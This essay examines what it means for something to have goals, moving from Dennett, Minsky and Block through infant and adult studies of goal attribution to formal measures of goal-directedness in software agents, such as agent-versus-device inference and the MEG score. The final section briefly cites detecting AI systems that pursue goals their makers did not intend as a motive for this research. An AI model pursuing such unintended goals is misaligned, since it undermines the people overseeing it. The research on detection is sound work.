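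Lightning is Dennett's closest example to water. An electrician told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one, so you can protect a water pump by making a better path more obvious. Dennett remarks that the strategy works a little even in such doubtful cases.

Attributing a goal works a little for water too. "The water wants to get to the valley" correctly predicts that water spilled from a bucket will run down the slope, but, as in the garden, "water runs downhill" predicts that just as well. Physics is also the easier way to predict how a rock slides down a slope, which *Grokking the Intentional Stance* gives as a simple case where the physical stance is most useful.

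Where the two descriptions of water differ, the one that mentions a goal is wrong. A rational agent in the hollow near the cliff would climb over the low rim to reach the long drop beyond it, but the water stays in the hollow. Even if the water is supposed to want to leave but be unable to, the description still fails for the stream that splits at a boulder. Nothing would stop water that wanted to reach the sea from taking the branch that leads there, yet some of it runs to the salt flat. One could adjust the water's supposed beliefs until they predicted all this, for example by saying that it knows only about the ground it touches and never plans ahead, but that would just be a longer way of saying that water runs downhill.

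It is harder to say whether a thermostat has goals. Dennett is willing to say that it turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. But the thermostat in Bennett's debate switches the boiler on at 66°F and off at 70°F. If a room cools from 69°F to 67°F with the boiler off, an agent that wanted 68°F would turn the boiler on, whereas the thermostat leaves it off until 66°F. We could say that it only wants the temperature to stay between 66°F and 70°F, but that just restates how the switch works and adds nothing for someone who already knows.

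Dennett calls the thermostat about as degenerate a case of belief as could hold anyone's attention for more than a moment. The same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, he notes, so its "belief" is hardly about temperature at all. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to check the weather stripping and buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to another job and easier to say what its states are about. He finds no point at which it suddenly acquires a real picture of the world.

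This view of the thermostat is sensible, but it is in some tension with his treatment of the lectern. If we should attribute a goal to something only when doing so predicts what easier methods don't, the simple thermostat seems to have a goal for the tenant but not for the heating engineer. The chess program doesn't raise this problem in practice, because even its programmers use the intentional stance when they play against it.

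### Martians on Wall Street

The engineer's knowledge of the thermostat suggests a general objection, which the philosopher Robert Nozick put to Dennett. He imagined Martians clever enough to understand people as well as engineers understand thermostats. They could calculate the movement of every particle on Wall Street and predict the closing figures days in advance. They would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to people, so people would seem to them to have no goals. This is close to Russell's suggestion that a physical account of animals might end talk of their desires.

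Dennett answers with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict exactly how the broker's fingers will move on the telephone and his vocal cords will vibrate. But countless other finger movements and vibrations, by this broker or someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern. Dennett compares them with someone who doesn't realise that many different devices could screw into a spark plug's socket and do its job, and so hasn't understood the engine.

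He also imagines a human and a Martian competing to predict what will happen after a telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen. They hear her say that the caller is bringing the boss home within the hour and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out with a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating many details, including that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a crash. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian who lacked the idea of a goal.

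The argument shows that complete physics can leave out a useful generalisation, but not yet that the generalisation is about goals. Martians who followed every molecule in the U-tube might also fail to notice that the water settles at the same level whatever its starting levels, and that can be described without mentioning goals. Much therefore depends on Dennett's further claim that the patterns in human behaviour can be described *only* from the intentional stance. This is plausible for the broker. A telephone call, a note and a nod across the trading floor have little in common physically, and they are all orders because someone wants the shares and lets the market know.

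### How short a description can be

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses the length of descriptions to distinguish a real pattern from one that an observer reads into the facts. He prints a frame of 900 dots in ten rows of 90. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the frame shows five black bars. Reporting the colour of each dot separately, as a "bit map", takes 900 bits. If the printer has made no mistakes, "ten black, ten white, repeat" describes the frame in far fewer.

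A description that lists a few exceptions to a rule can still be shorter than the bit map. Suppose the rule takes 100 bits and each exception takes 10, enough to give the position of any one dot. If the rule gets nine dots wrong, the whole description takes 190 bits. If it gets 80 wrong, the description takes 900 bits and no longer saves anything, although a cleverer code could handle more mistakes. Dennett holds that a pattern exists if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

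His main example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It is played on a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each tick, a square turns on or stays on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, it stays as it was. Otherwise, it turns off or stays off. These rules are the entire physics of this world, and anyone can apply them without error.

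Certain groups of squares move across the grid, and others destroy them on contact. One could in principle build a general-purpose computer from such parts. Dennett quotes an estimate that a machine containing such a computer and able to copy itself would take up about ten trillion squares. At a millimetre each, they would fill a screen 3 kilometres across. The computer could run a chess program and play against itself.

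Somebody could predict the computer's next move by applying Conway's rule to trillions of squares for hundreds of thousands of ticks. Or they could work out which groups of squares stand for which pieces, and ask what White's best move is. The second method is riskier, since the program may play badly or stray squares may drift into the machine and wreck it, but it takes far less work.

This is a better answer to Nozick than the Martians are. Nothing in the grid is hidden and its one law is fully known, so the goal can't be standing in for undiscovered physics. The description in terms of chess is still far shorter than the description in terms of squares. Attributing a goal to water doesn't shorten the description in this way. "It runs downhill" already describes a real pattern in a great many molecules very briefly, and "it wants to get down" is no shorter and no more accurate.

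Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who each have a compact account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both accounts predict her behaviour well over the years, but they disagree in some cases, including whether she will kill herself, and each man treats his own failures as noise. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which account gives her real desires, even after one of them gets the most important prediction right. The same would apply to Scheffler's cat. If "it is after a mouse" and "it is after a bird" accounted equally well for everything the cat ever did, there might be no answer to which it was after. Woodfield, who thinks the cat's goal is what it wants, would say that there is an answer but the cat's behaviour doesn't reveal it.

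### A description of the end inside the machine

Even Dennett thought that explanation can't stop at goals. A theory that treats part of a brain as reading a message or obeying a command assumes intelligence it hasn't explained. Dennett called this a loan of intelligence, because the theorist must eventually show how parts with no intelligence of their own do the reading or obeying. Programmers have done this for chess, since each step of the program is simple arithmetic.

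Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, starts "Intentions", a short chapter of *The Society of Mind* (1986), with a ball rolling down a slope. The ball seems to try to get round the obstacles in its path, and someone who knew nothing about gravity might think it had the goal of moving down. Minsky says this impression is only in the watcher's mind.

Minsky compares the ball with Builder, a program that stacks blocks. If someone takes its blocks away, Builder takes them back, and if someone knocks its tower down, Builder rebuilds it. This makes it seem to want a tower, but it looks more like the ball once we know that it only keeps finding blocks and putting them on other blocks. Minsky concludes that persistence isn't enough for a system to have a goal. The system must also contain some image or description of the state it wants. With a description of the finished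 tower, a program could compare it with the tower it has built and stop when they match, instead of adding another block.

*Difference-Engines*, the previous chapter, gives the full design. A difference-engine contains a description of a desired situation and parts that respond to differences between that situation and the actual one. Each part's action tends to reduce the difference that triggered it. The idea comes from the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1957. In *Intentions and Goals*, a chapter of his later book *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky adds resourcefulness to aim and persistence, and says that no machine had clearly shown all three before the General Problem Solver.

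A chess program fits this account fairly well. It contains a test for checkmate, which describes the end without listing every position that would count, and a way of scoring positions short of checkmate. Unlike the simplest kind of difference-engine, it looks ahead. A machine that had to reduce the difference at every step would never give up its queen, and would get stuck much as water does behind the rim of a hollow. The chess program compares the positions its moves would lead to, so it can accept a loss now to reach checkmate later.

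Requiring an inner description would exclude the river, the marble and the ball, but Minsky then weakens this requirement. He says it is futile to ask whether difference-engines "really" want anything, because the distinction exists only in some observer's mind. He reports that the physicist Jean Le Rond d'Alembert showed that one can predict a rolling ball's motion perfectly by treating it as a difference-engine whose goal is to reduce its own energy. But the description of a low-energy state is in the physicist's equations, not in the ball, so by the definition in the previous chapter the ball moves like a difference-engine without being one. Minsky seems to want both an objective test for goals and the freedom to ignore it when convenient.

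Dennett takes the opposite order. For him, we first find that the intentional stance works, that is, treating a thing as having beliefs and desires, and then try to interpret some of its inner states as representations. A rule that describes how a system behaves need not be written anywhere in it, just as the principles of aerodynamics are not written in a bird's wing. Suppose a program scores positions partly by how many squares its pieces can reach. It may regularly bring its queen out early, and an opponent who says "it wants its queen out early" will predict it well, although no line of the program is about doing that. Minsky's requirement, taken strictly, rules out getting the queen out early as one of the program's goals. That seems too strict for understanding how the program plays, but reasonable for finding what the program compares its position with.

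### Playing from a table

Dennett's test looks at behaviour, so it seems to give the same answer for any two machines that behave alike. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that their internal workings still matter, and that the ability to converse sensibly is not enough for intelligence. He imagined programmers who list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's contributions make sense. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types the next line. It can reply sensibly to anything, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

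His other example is Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at the same time, with Black against the first and White against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, copies the second's reply in his game against the first, and so on. He appears to play brilliantly, and he can't lose both games, since the two grandmasters are really playing each other.

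A chess machine of the same kind would have a table listing the best move in every position. Tables like this already exist for positions with seven pieces or fewer, and a program that uses them plays such endings perfectly without looking ahead. Treating this program as a player that wants to win works as well as treating a program that searches that way. If Dennett's test is right, the program that uses tables wants to win too.

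Dennett's remarks about combinatorial explosion suggest the reply that nothing we actually meet and can predict as a rational agent will be a giant table. Small additions to what a system can do tend to multiply the complexity it needs inside, so a brain, which is finite, compact and fast, must work by some economical set of principles. Dennett also says that his apparently shallow test severely constrains what a real believer can be like inside, because the more ways a system has of perceiving and acting, the more closely its inner organisation has to fit its surroundings, as the improved thermostat illustrates. Nobody could build a complete table for chess, which has more than 10⁴⁴ possible positions, and Block's table is far larger. With 100 sentences in an hour and 10¹⁵ candidates for each, it would have to cover 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

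Block had considered this objection. His machine only has to be logically possible, he says, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. Anyone who adds that an intelligent system must avoid the explosion has put a condition on what happens inside the system, which concedes his point. He also describes a machine that imitates a person by calculating the paths of all the particles in the person's body, rather as Dennett's Martians do. This machine might run for years without any explosion, and he doesn't think it would be intelligent either.

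Block is probably right about intelligence, but goals are a slightly different matter. The tests on rats suggest how to compare the two chess players. Suppose the rules change so that the player who gets checkmated wins. A programmer can reverse the score for checkmate in the program that searches, and it will start looking for moves that get it checkmated. The table will keep giving the old moves until someone works out every entry again. The table player is like the rat that keeps pressing the lever after its food has gone bad, because its moves depend on what led to a win when someone compiled the table, not on what leads to a win now. This is a reason to say that the table player's moves serve an end that it does not have. Block could answer with a larger table that also lists moves for the new rules. That machine would pass this test, and one would need another change to tell it from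 the program that searches.

### Games that nobody watches

Two chess programs can play each other all night in an empty office. If goals existed only in relation to someone's attempt to predict, as Dennett seemed to suggest in 1971, neither program would want to win until somebody tried to predict its moves. By 1981 he had withdrawn that suggestion, saying that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether it would succeed if they did is "perfectly objective". On this later view, the programs want to win even when nobody is watching, and a frog that nobody has discovered can still be looking for air.

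It remains unclear who has to gain from the prediction. If the gain is saved effort, the Martians gain nothing from the intentional stance, and neither does the engineer when predicting a thermostat. Dennett's later definition helps, because a description can be shorter than the bit map even if someone has time to use the bit map. Computer scientists have since tried to turn ideas like this into formal measures. But comparing a description in terms of goals with the alternatives still requires deciding which descriptions to compare and how much error to accept in exchange for a shorter one. Dennett says that the choice between two equally real patterns is up to the observer.

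If Minsky's inner description is the test, a program can have a goal in a game nobody watches, because its test for checkmate is there whether or not anybody reads it. Minsky leaves observers to decide only whether to call this "wanting". Block's view doesn't depend on observers either, since it concerns how the program produces its moves. The disagreement appears in an ending that both programs play perfectly, one by searching and the other by using a table. Both have the goal of winning by Dennett's test, but only the program that searches has it by Minsky's, because the table player can choose its moves without any description of checkmate.

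## Moving shapes watched by infants and adults

People attribute goals quickly, without applying any test. Psychologists have studied what prompts them to do so, mostly with films of simple shapes. A triangle on a screen has no muscles, fuel or circuits, so if it looks purposive, the reason must be how it moves and what happens around it.

### A fight between triangles

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes by photographing cardboard shapes on a glass plate, moving them a short distance between pictures. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door.

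Thirty-four undergraduate women watched the film and wrote down what happened. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she ended up calling the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living things, mostly people, though two saw birds. In a typical account, two men fight and a girl goes into a room to get out of the way. The experimenters told another 36 women to treat the shapes as people and asked them questions about the film. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive, a bully or something similar, and 33 said the disc went into the house to hide or to get away from the fight. Because this second group had been given that instruction, only the free descriptions show that viewers see the shapes as living things unprompted.

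Heider and Simmel couldn't easily avoid such language either. In their own summary, they write that the triangles "fight" and that one "chases" the others, because they thought a purely geometrical account would be too complicated and too hard to understand. As with the chess program on Conway's grid, describing the goals takes far fewer words than describing the movements. But the shapes were pieces of cardboard and didn't want anything. Dennett could reply that the pattern is real because the film-makers planned it. That seems right, but then the goals in the story are ones the film-makers invented for the shapes.

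Heider and Simmel also tried to work out what viewers relied on. The door moves only when a shape touches it, whereas the shapes also move alone, so viewers said that a shape moved the door and never the reverse. When one shape follows another without touching it, the movement is ambiguous. Heider and Simmel compare it to two animals running in file through high grass. If a dog is behind a rabbit, we see a chase, but if a small rabbit is behind a big one, we see the small one following.

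The experimenters ran the film backwards for 44 other women. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. One saw a prisoner escape from his executioner, and another saw parents arguing over a child.

Viewers also could not tell the disc's motive from its movement alone. The disc enters the house the same way whether it is hiding or looking for something, much as Scheffler's cat crouches the same way for a mouse or a bird. Because the triangles were fighting at the time, most viewers concluded that the disc was hiding.

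Heider later gave a more general account of what makes an event look like somebody's doing in *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958). In his example, a man on a mountain can shelter from falling stones because they will not change course to hit him, but an enemy throwing stones will come round the shelter. Heider thought that people see purpose where different means lead to the same end, a feature he called equifinality. This is close to James's criterion of mind, but Heider used it to explain how people perceive one another.

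The 1944 film doesn't test that idea, because its shapes also start moving by themselves, hit each other and run away. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* points out that many later researchers have still used the original film. To find out whether convergence matters, experimenters need displays in which they can change one feature at a time.

### A jump over nothing

Infants can't describe what they saw, so psychologists measure how long they look at something. The experimenter shows an infant the same film repeatedly until the infant loses interest, a process called habituation, and then shows two new films. If infants look longer at one of these, the experimenter usually concludes that they didn't expect what happened in it.

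Chuey, Asaba and colleagues (2021), in *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, describe the procedure of one such study. The infants saw the first film between 6 and 14 times. They moved on to the new films once their total looking time over the latest three showings was less than half the total over the first three. Each new film ran until the infant looked away for two seconds or had watched for a minute.

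Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, used this kind of method with a small circle that jumped over a barrier on its way to a large circle and stopped beside it. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters removed the barrier. In one new film, the small circle made the same jump with no barrier there, and in the other it went straight to the large circle.

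The jump was familiar and the straight path was new, so infants who noticed only the movement should have looked longer at the straight path. The infants instead looked longer at the jump. Infants who had earlier watched the circle jump with no barrier in its way did not show this difference. In a 1993 draft, Gergely and colleagues concluded that 12-month-olds can work out an agent's goal from how its movements converge on one outcome, and can judge whether an action is a sensible way to reach it. They took this as evidence that infants adopt Dennett's intentional stance.

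The infants expected plasticity, meaning the same end state reached by a different path. Water would meet this expectation too. If someone lifts a boulder out of a stream, the water stops bending around that spot and runs through it. So an infant could make correct predictions of this kind about a thing that has no goal. The experiment shows that infants relate a movement to its end state, but it is less clear that they distinguish an end state from a goal.

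Other experiments have found the same effect. In one described by Chuey and colleagues, a figure jumps over barriers of slightly different heights and adjusts each jump to fit. A lower barrier then appears, and the figure either makes a low jump or jumps as high as before. Twenty 6-month-olds tested in the laboratory looked longer at the needlessly high jump. Another 27 infants, aged 6 to 13 months, watched at home during video calls. Taking this study together with three others on children, the researchers found that online and in-person testing gave comparable results.

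### Variation, efficiency and self-propulsion

Infants can attribute goals to things that don't look like people. Csibra and Gergely's *Teleological understanding of actions* lists experiments in which infants attributed goals to hands, puppets, robots, boxes, balls and flat shapes on a screen.

An earlier report had suggested that 6-month-olds attributed goals only to people and human-like robots. *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants* (Csibra, 2008) tested this with a moving box. The box varied its approach slightly but always took an efficient route, as a walker might pass a tree on either side. The 6.5-month-olds treated the box as having a goal, and Csibra concluded that variability was the most important behavioural cue for identifying a goal-directed agent. Of the infant studies, this one comes closest to testing Heider's suggestion. But the evidence that infants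 of this age do not attribute goals to a box came from a different study, so other differences between the displays may have contributed to the result.

A lack of variation may also explain why some experiments found that infants did not attribute goals to unfamiliar actions. *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy* argues that those displays lacked two cues: different routes to the same end, and a noticeable effect when the action reached it.

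Infants also take into account how efficiently an agent moves. Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, showed nine-month-olds an agent that went round a wall to reach an object. Some infants saw a detour no longer than the wall required, while others saw the agent go much further out than it had to. A second object then appeared. The infants expected the agent to keep approaching the first object only if its detour had been efficient. Both groups had seen the agent get past the wall and arrive at the same place, so seeing this was not enough to create the expectation.

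A winding river fails this test because, on a flat plain, it may travel three kilometres to get one kilometre closer to the sea, with no visible obstacle in the way. But rain running down a steep gully takes a fairly direct route, so efficiency would distinguish only some flowing water from agents.

Self-propulsion, or starting to move without a push, is the weakest of these three cues to a goal, and water on a slope seems to show it too. *When shapes are more than shapes* reports that babies only a few days old prefer to look at shapes that start moving by themselves or change speed. *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?* reports that 5-month-olds attribute goals to nonhuman agents as well as to people. But Csibra and Gergely describe an experiment in which infants attributed a goal to a shape without any evidence of how it had started to move. Self-propulsion may make a goal easier to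 see, but infants don't seem to require it.

Infants do not attribute goals to everything. *Agency Attribution in Infancy* describes earlier experiments in which infants did not treat a mechanical claw as an agent unless it showed particular signs of being one.

### What longer looking means

A critic could say that the infants expect moving things to take the shortest path without knowing anything about goals. Csibra and Gergely answer that a path can only be the shortest path *to* somewhere, so infants with this expectation must already relate the movement to an end. That is true, but the end could be just the place where the movement stops. Someone can expect rain to take the steepest way down to a pond without thinking that the rain is trying to get there.

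Experiments that vary more than path length give better evidence that infants are not just following a rule about short paths. Infants do not treat a shorter route as more efficient if the agent has to squeeze through a narrow gap, and they treat an action with fewer steps as more efficient than one with more. Danger also seems to matter. In *Dangerous Ground* (2022), one-year-olds watched an agent jump over either a deep trench or a shallow one, with exactly the same movement. They looked for about 22 seconds when it chose the deep trench and about 18 seconds when it chose the shallow one. When a lifeless object appeared over the trenches instead, their looking times did not differ significantly. The infants apparently considered what might happen to the agent if it fell, which a rule about short paths does not cover.

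Infants can misjudge how efficient an action is. Csibra and Gergely report that infants sometimes expect a person to do something physically impossible because it looks like the most efficient way to reach the goal. They suggest that infants who don't yet know how bodies move rely on simpler measures, such as the length of a path.

It is also uncertain whether infants use goals to predict what will happen next. Infants who look longer at a needless jump may only be noticing something odd once it has begun. Other experiments track where infants look before an action is complete. In 2012, Erin Cannon and Amanda Woodward reported that after two objects swapped places, 11-month-olds expected a hand to reach for the same object as before, in its new position. Ganglmayer and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, repeated the experiment in several laboratories and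 found that infants anticipated the hand's old path, not its old goal. FORRT's *Infants generate goal‐based action predictions*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists this as a failure to replicate.

That replication concerned a reaching hand and eye movements, so it does not overturn the experiments with jumping circles. But looking times and anticipatory eye movements can disagree even within one experiment. In *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, nine-month-olds watched an agent disappear behind a round screen on its way to one of two objects. When the objects changed places, the infants' looking times suggested that they expected the agent to keep its goal. However, they did not look ahead to that goal while the agent was hidden. This is hard to explain if goals are useful to infants because they help with prediction.

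Other experiments do suggest that infants can go beyond what they have seen. Csibra and Gergely describe one-year-olds who saw an agent jump and inferred a hidden barrier. Wagner and Carey (2005), in *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, used a chase between shapes to test whether infants could work out how an unfinished movement would end, and the results suggested that they could. The researchers used results from 43 infants and discarded those of 19 others, nearly a third of the infants tested, mostly because they were too fussy to finish.

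Psychologists still disagree about whether infants look longer at some events than at others because of expectations about agents and objects or because of simpler visual features, a debate described in *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*. They also disagree about the role of experience. Infants start reaching for objects at about 4 or 5 months, as Liu and colleagues (2019) note, so a 6-month-old could have learned something about goals from its own actions. But it can't have learned from its own body how a box moves, and Csibra took his result to show that the tendency does not come entirely from experience. *The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* (2025) reports that recent theories allow for both experience and visible cues.

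Even if infants see goals, they may not be attributing thoughts or desires. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) illustrates the difference with the question of why the chicken crossed the road. Two possible answers are "To get to the other side" and "It wanted to be on the other side", and only the second mentions the chicken's mind. Csibra and Gergely think infants begin with the simpler kind of answer, which relates an action to a possible future state and the obstacles in the way. They later called people's constant search for such explanations a "teleological obsession", and doubted that other animals share it.

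### When adults accept a purpose

Adults are more selective, at least when they have time to think. Lombrozo and Carey gave 36 Harvard undergraduates short stories and asked them to judge explanations of what had happened. In one story, Sally owns a canyon park where tourists picnic in caves and like the large ones because they echo. The story had three versions, each ending with large caves.

| How the caves became large | Students who accepted "Because larger caves produce audible echoes" |
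|---|---|
| Sally enlarged them to produce louder echoes | 86% |
| Sally enlarged them because tourists liked large caves, but did not know that echoes were the reason | 50% |
| Sally enlarged them by accident while making them safer | 17% |

The percentages also cover similar stories about tools and parts of animals. The kind of object made no detectable difference, but the way it had acquired its useful feature did.

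The accident version supports Wright's formula. Large caves produce echoes there too, but the echoes did not help to bring about the enlargement, and few students accepted them as an explanation. The middle version is harder to reconcile with his formula. Sally would not have enlarged the caves if they had not produced echoes, yet half the students rejected the explanation.

In another experiment, Lombrozo and Carey asked students whether the change would have happened without its useful effect. The students recognised that it probably would not have in 81% of their answers, but accepted the corresponding explanation only 53% of the time, so they were not rejecting explanations simply because they had missed the connection.

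Students were more likely to accept a feature's useful effect as an explanation when the same process had also produced other features. In one story, Fred creates weed-eating gophers and copies whatever features sell best, without knowing why his customers like them. He notices that gophers with pointed claws are popular and gives the claws to all of them. The useful effect here is that pointed claws damage weed roots. When students read a single story of this kind, 58% accepted the useful effect as an explanation. When they first read two stories in which Fred had done the same with other features, 81% accepted it. Repeating stories about accidents did not raise acceptance.

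Students also accepted explanations by function for traits that nobody had intended. They accepted them for 94% of the traits that came from natural selection and 78% of those that came from selective breeding, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Lombrozo and Carey propose that people explain things to get information they can use in new cases, an idea they call Explanation for Export. Someone explaining a forest fire mentions the unattended campfire and leaves out the oxygen, although the fire needed both. Oxygen is nearly always present, so mentioning the campfire is more useful for predicting or preventing the next fire. A purpose is likewise worth mentioning if it will make a difference in future cases.

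This resembles Braithwaite's account of when it is worth citing an end, but he was explaining philosophically what makes an explanation good, while they were describing how people judge explanations. Their evidence about prediction is indirect. In the final experiment, students who accepted an explanation by function rated a similar new story as more plausible than other students did, at 6.2 against 5.5 on a seven-point scale. That fits the proposal but does not show that the explanation helped anyone predict anything.

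The experiments concerned features of things. But an adult who applied the same standards to a river would reject the claim that it flows "in order to reach the sea", because the sea does not help to cause the flow, no matter how predictable the flow is.

### Hurried scientists

Young children accept more purposes in nature than adults do. Lombrozo and Carey describe research by the psychologist Deborah Kelemen in which children said that clouds are for raining. She also asked children whether a rock was pointed because bits of material had piled up on it or because being pointed kept animals from sitting on it. They preferred the explanation about animals.

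Some evidence conflicts with this. Frank Keil asked second graders why plants and emeralds are green. They preferred an explanation by purpose for the plant and by physical mechanism for the emerald. Kelemen objected that Keil's purposive explanation used phrases such as "better for the plants", which suit living things and may have given the answer away.

Education may restrain this tendency without removing it. In a 2013 study by Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston, physical scientists at leading American universities judged whether statements were true or false, either at speed or without a time limit. Some of the statements gave nature a purpose it does not have, such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". The scientists accepted fewer of these overall than students and other adults did, but they accepted more when they had to hurry. They still judged the control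 statements accurately, so haste had not made them careless in general. In a further study, physical scientists did no better than scholars in the humanities.

Kelemen and her colleagues concluded that explaining things by purposes is a default that even scientists have to override. But "so that", which appears in some of the statements, can also mean "with the result that". Trees do produce oxygen, and animals can breathe as a result, so a scientist in a hurry might check those facts and miss the claim about purpose. This explanation works less well for statements with "in order to", such as that the Earth has an ozone layer in order to protect it from ultraviolet light.

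The experimenters could count these answers as mistakes only if they already knew that the purposes were absent. They could not have learned that by asking scientists, whether or not the scientists had to answer quickly. The reason to deny that trees make oxygen for animals comes from biology. Oxygen is a by-product of a process that makes sugar for the tree, and the tree would release it even if no animal were there to breathe it.

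## Software agents whose goals are measured

Asking people can't settle which things have goals, so some computer scientists have tried to calculate the answer. Software suits this work because an experimenter can run a program thousands of times, change one feature of its surroundings and record every move. The researchers also want to be able to detect whether an AI system is pursuing a goal that its makers did not intend.

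### An agent or a device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation. An observer watches something move and considers two hypotheses. If it is a device, it follows a fixed rule that links what it meets to what it does. If it is an agent, it chooses the moves that best serve some goal. The observer gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, works out how probable each makes the observed path, and applies Bayes' rule:

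probability that it is an agent = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the path if the thing is an agent, and D is its probability if the thing is a device.

In their test world, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and usually makes a move that gets it there soonest, but it can make mistakes. A device knows only what is in the next square and which way it last moved. It can face 24 situations, with four possible moves in each, so there are nearly 300 trillion possible rules. A averages over all the goals and D over all the rules, so the observer can't favour either hypothesis by picking a goal or a rule to fit the path afterwards.

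The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability. A lower number means a better explanation, and each additional point divides the probability by about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
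| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

The direct path to the magenta balloon is over 900 times as probable for an agent as for a device. For the random path, both hypotheses score worse than guessing each move at random, which would score 138.6. The path that changes direction is classified as an agent's only because Orseau and his co-authors allowed agents to switch goals. Without goal switching, the agent hypothesis scores 92.1, which is worse than the device hypothesis. Allowing agents to switch goals helps with Okasha's point that people often pursue a goal briefly and then drop it.

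Orseau and colleagues also discuss some familiar cases informally. Newton's laws explain why a stone falls in a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal take about equally long to state. One of the neural networks in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can choose good moves without looking ahead. Describing this network as a device would take an enormous list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is very short.

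Even so, the paper's method can wrongly classify an object like the stone as an agent. Suppose a puck slides in a straight line across 20 empty squares of the grid and hits a balloon. By the paper's formulas, this path has a probability of at least 1 in 84 under the agent hypothesis but only roughly 1 in 1,800 under the device hypothesis, because the observer starts with no idea which way a device will move on empty ground. The observer would therefore put the chance that the puck is an agent at about 95%. If the observer also includes the rule "keep sliding the same way" and gives it a tenth of the device hypothesis's weight, the odds become about eight to one in favour of a device.

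So the result depends on the observer's knowledge of physics, which shapes the list of rules. The paper describes the result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases. But then an observer who has never seen ice should conclude that a puck has a goal, which is the kind of dependence on ignorance that made Russell's view of rivers hard to accept.

Program length doesn't provide a neutral list either. Anyone can describe an agent as a device by writing a program that works out the agent's best moves. This device description is never much longer than the agent description, so Orseau and his co-authors suggest counting the program's running time as well as its length.

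### The mouse and the cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between agent and device with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In its simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. Calculating MEG for the mouse takes five steps.

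1. Draw a diagram of causes. The position of the cheese affects the mouse's move, and the two together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese.
2. Choose a decision and a target. Here the decision is the move and the target is the cheese, worth +1 if the mouse gets it and −1 if it doesn't.
3. For each possible rate of success, find the most random way of behaving that achieves it. For a rate of 80%, this means going towards the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side it is on.
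4. Find which of these ways of behaving best predicts the actual mouse.
5. Subtract the score that a coin toss would get as a prediction.

Entropy is a measure of randomness, and the third step maximises it to avoid assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does. For a single choice between two moves, the result is

MEG = the highest possible average of [ln p − ln ½]

where p is the probability that the prediction gave to the move the mouse made. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the score is 0 + 0.69 = 0.69. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, and the score is 0.19.

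| What the mouse does | How often it gets the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 100% | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 80% | 0.19 |
| Moves at random | 50% | 0 |
| Always goes left | 50% | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but knowing about the cheese doesn't help predict where it will go. A mouse that always moves away from the cheese scores as high as one that always reaches it, because its record is equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could instead give the mouse that moves away a negative score.

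The score is the same whether the cheese is worth 1 point or 100. But longer tasks allow higher scores, because the score adds up over decisions. Ten choices between two moves can give a score of up to 6.9, so a higher score on a longer task does not necessarily mean a stronger goal.

The experiments used a grid of 4 by 10 squares, in which an agent has to get from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes pushes it an extra square upward. An agent that moved at random 10% of the time scored 2.4 when measured against the reward the program actually gave, and one that did so 50% of the time scored 0.2. The same agents scored 26.1 and 2.9 when measured against the goal that an algorithm found to fit their behaviour best.

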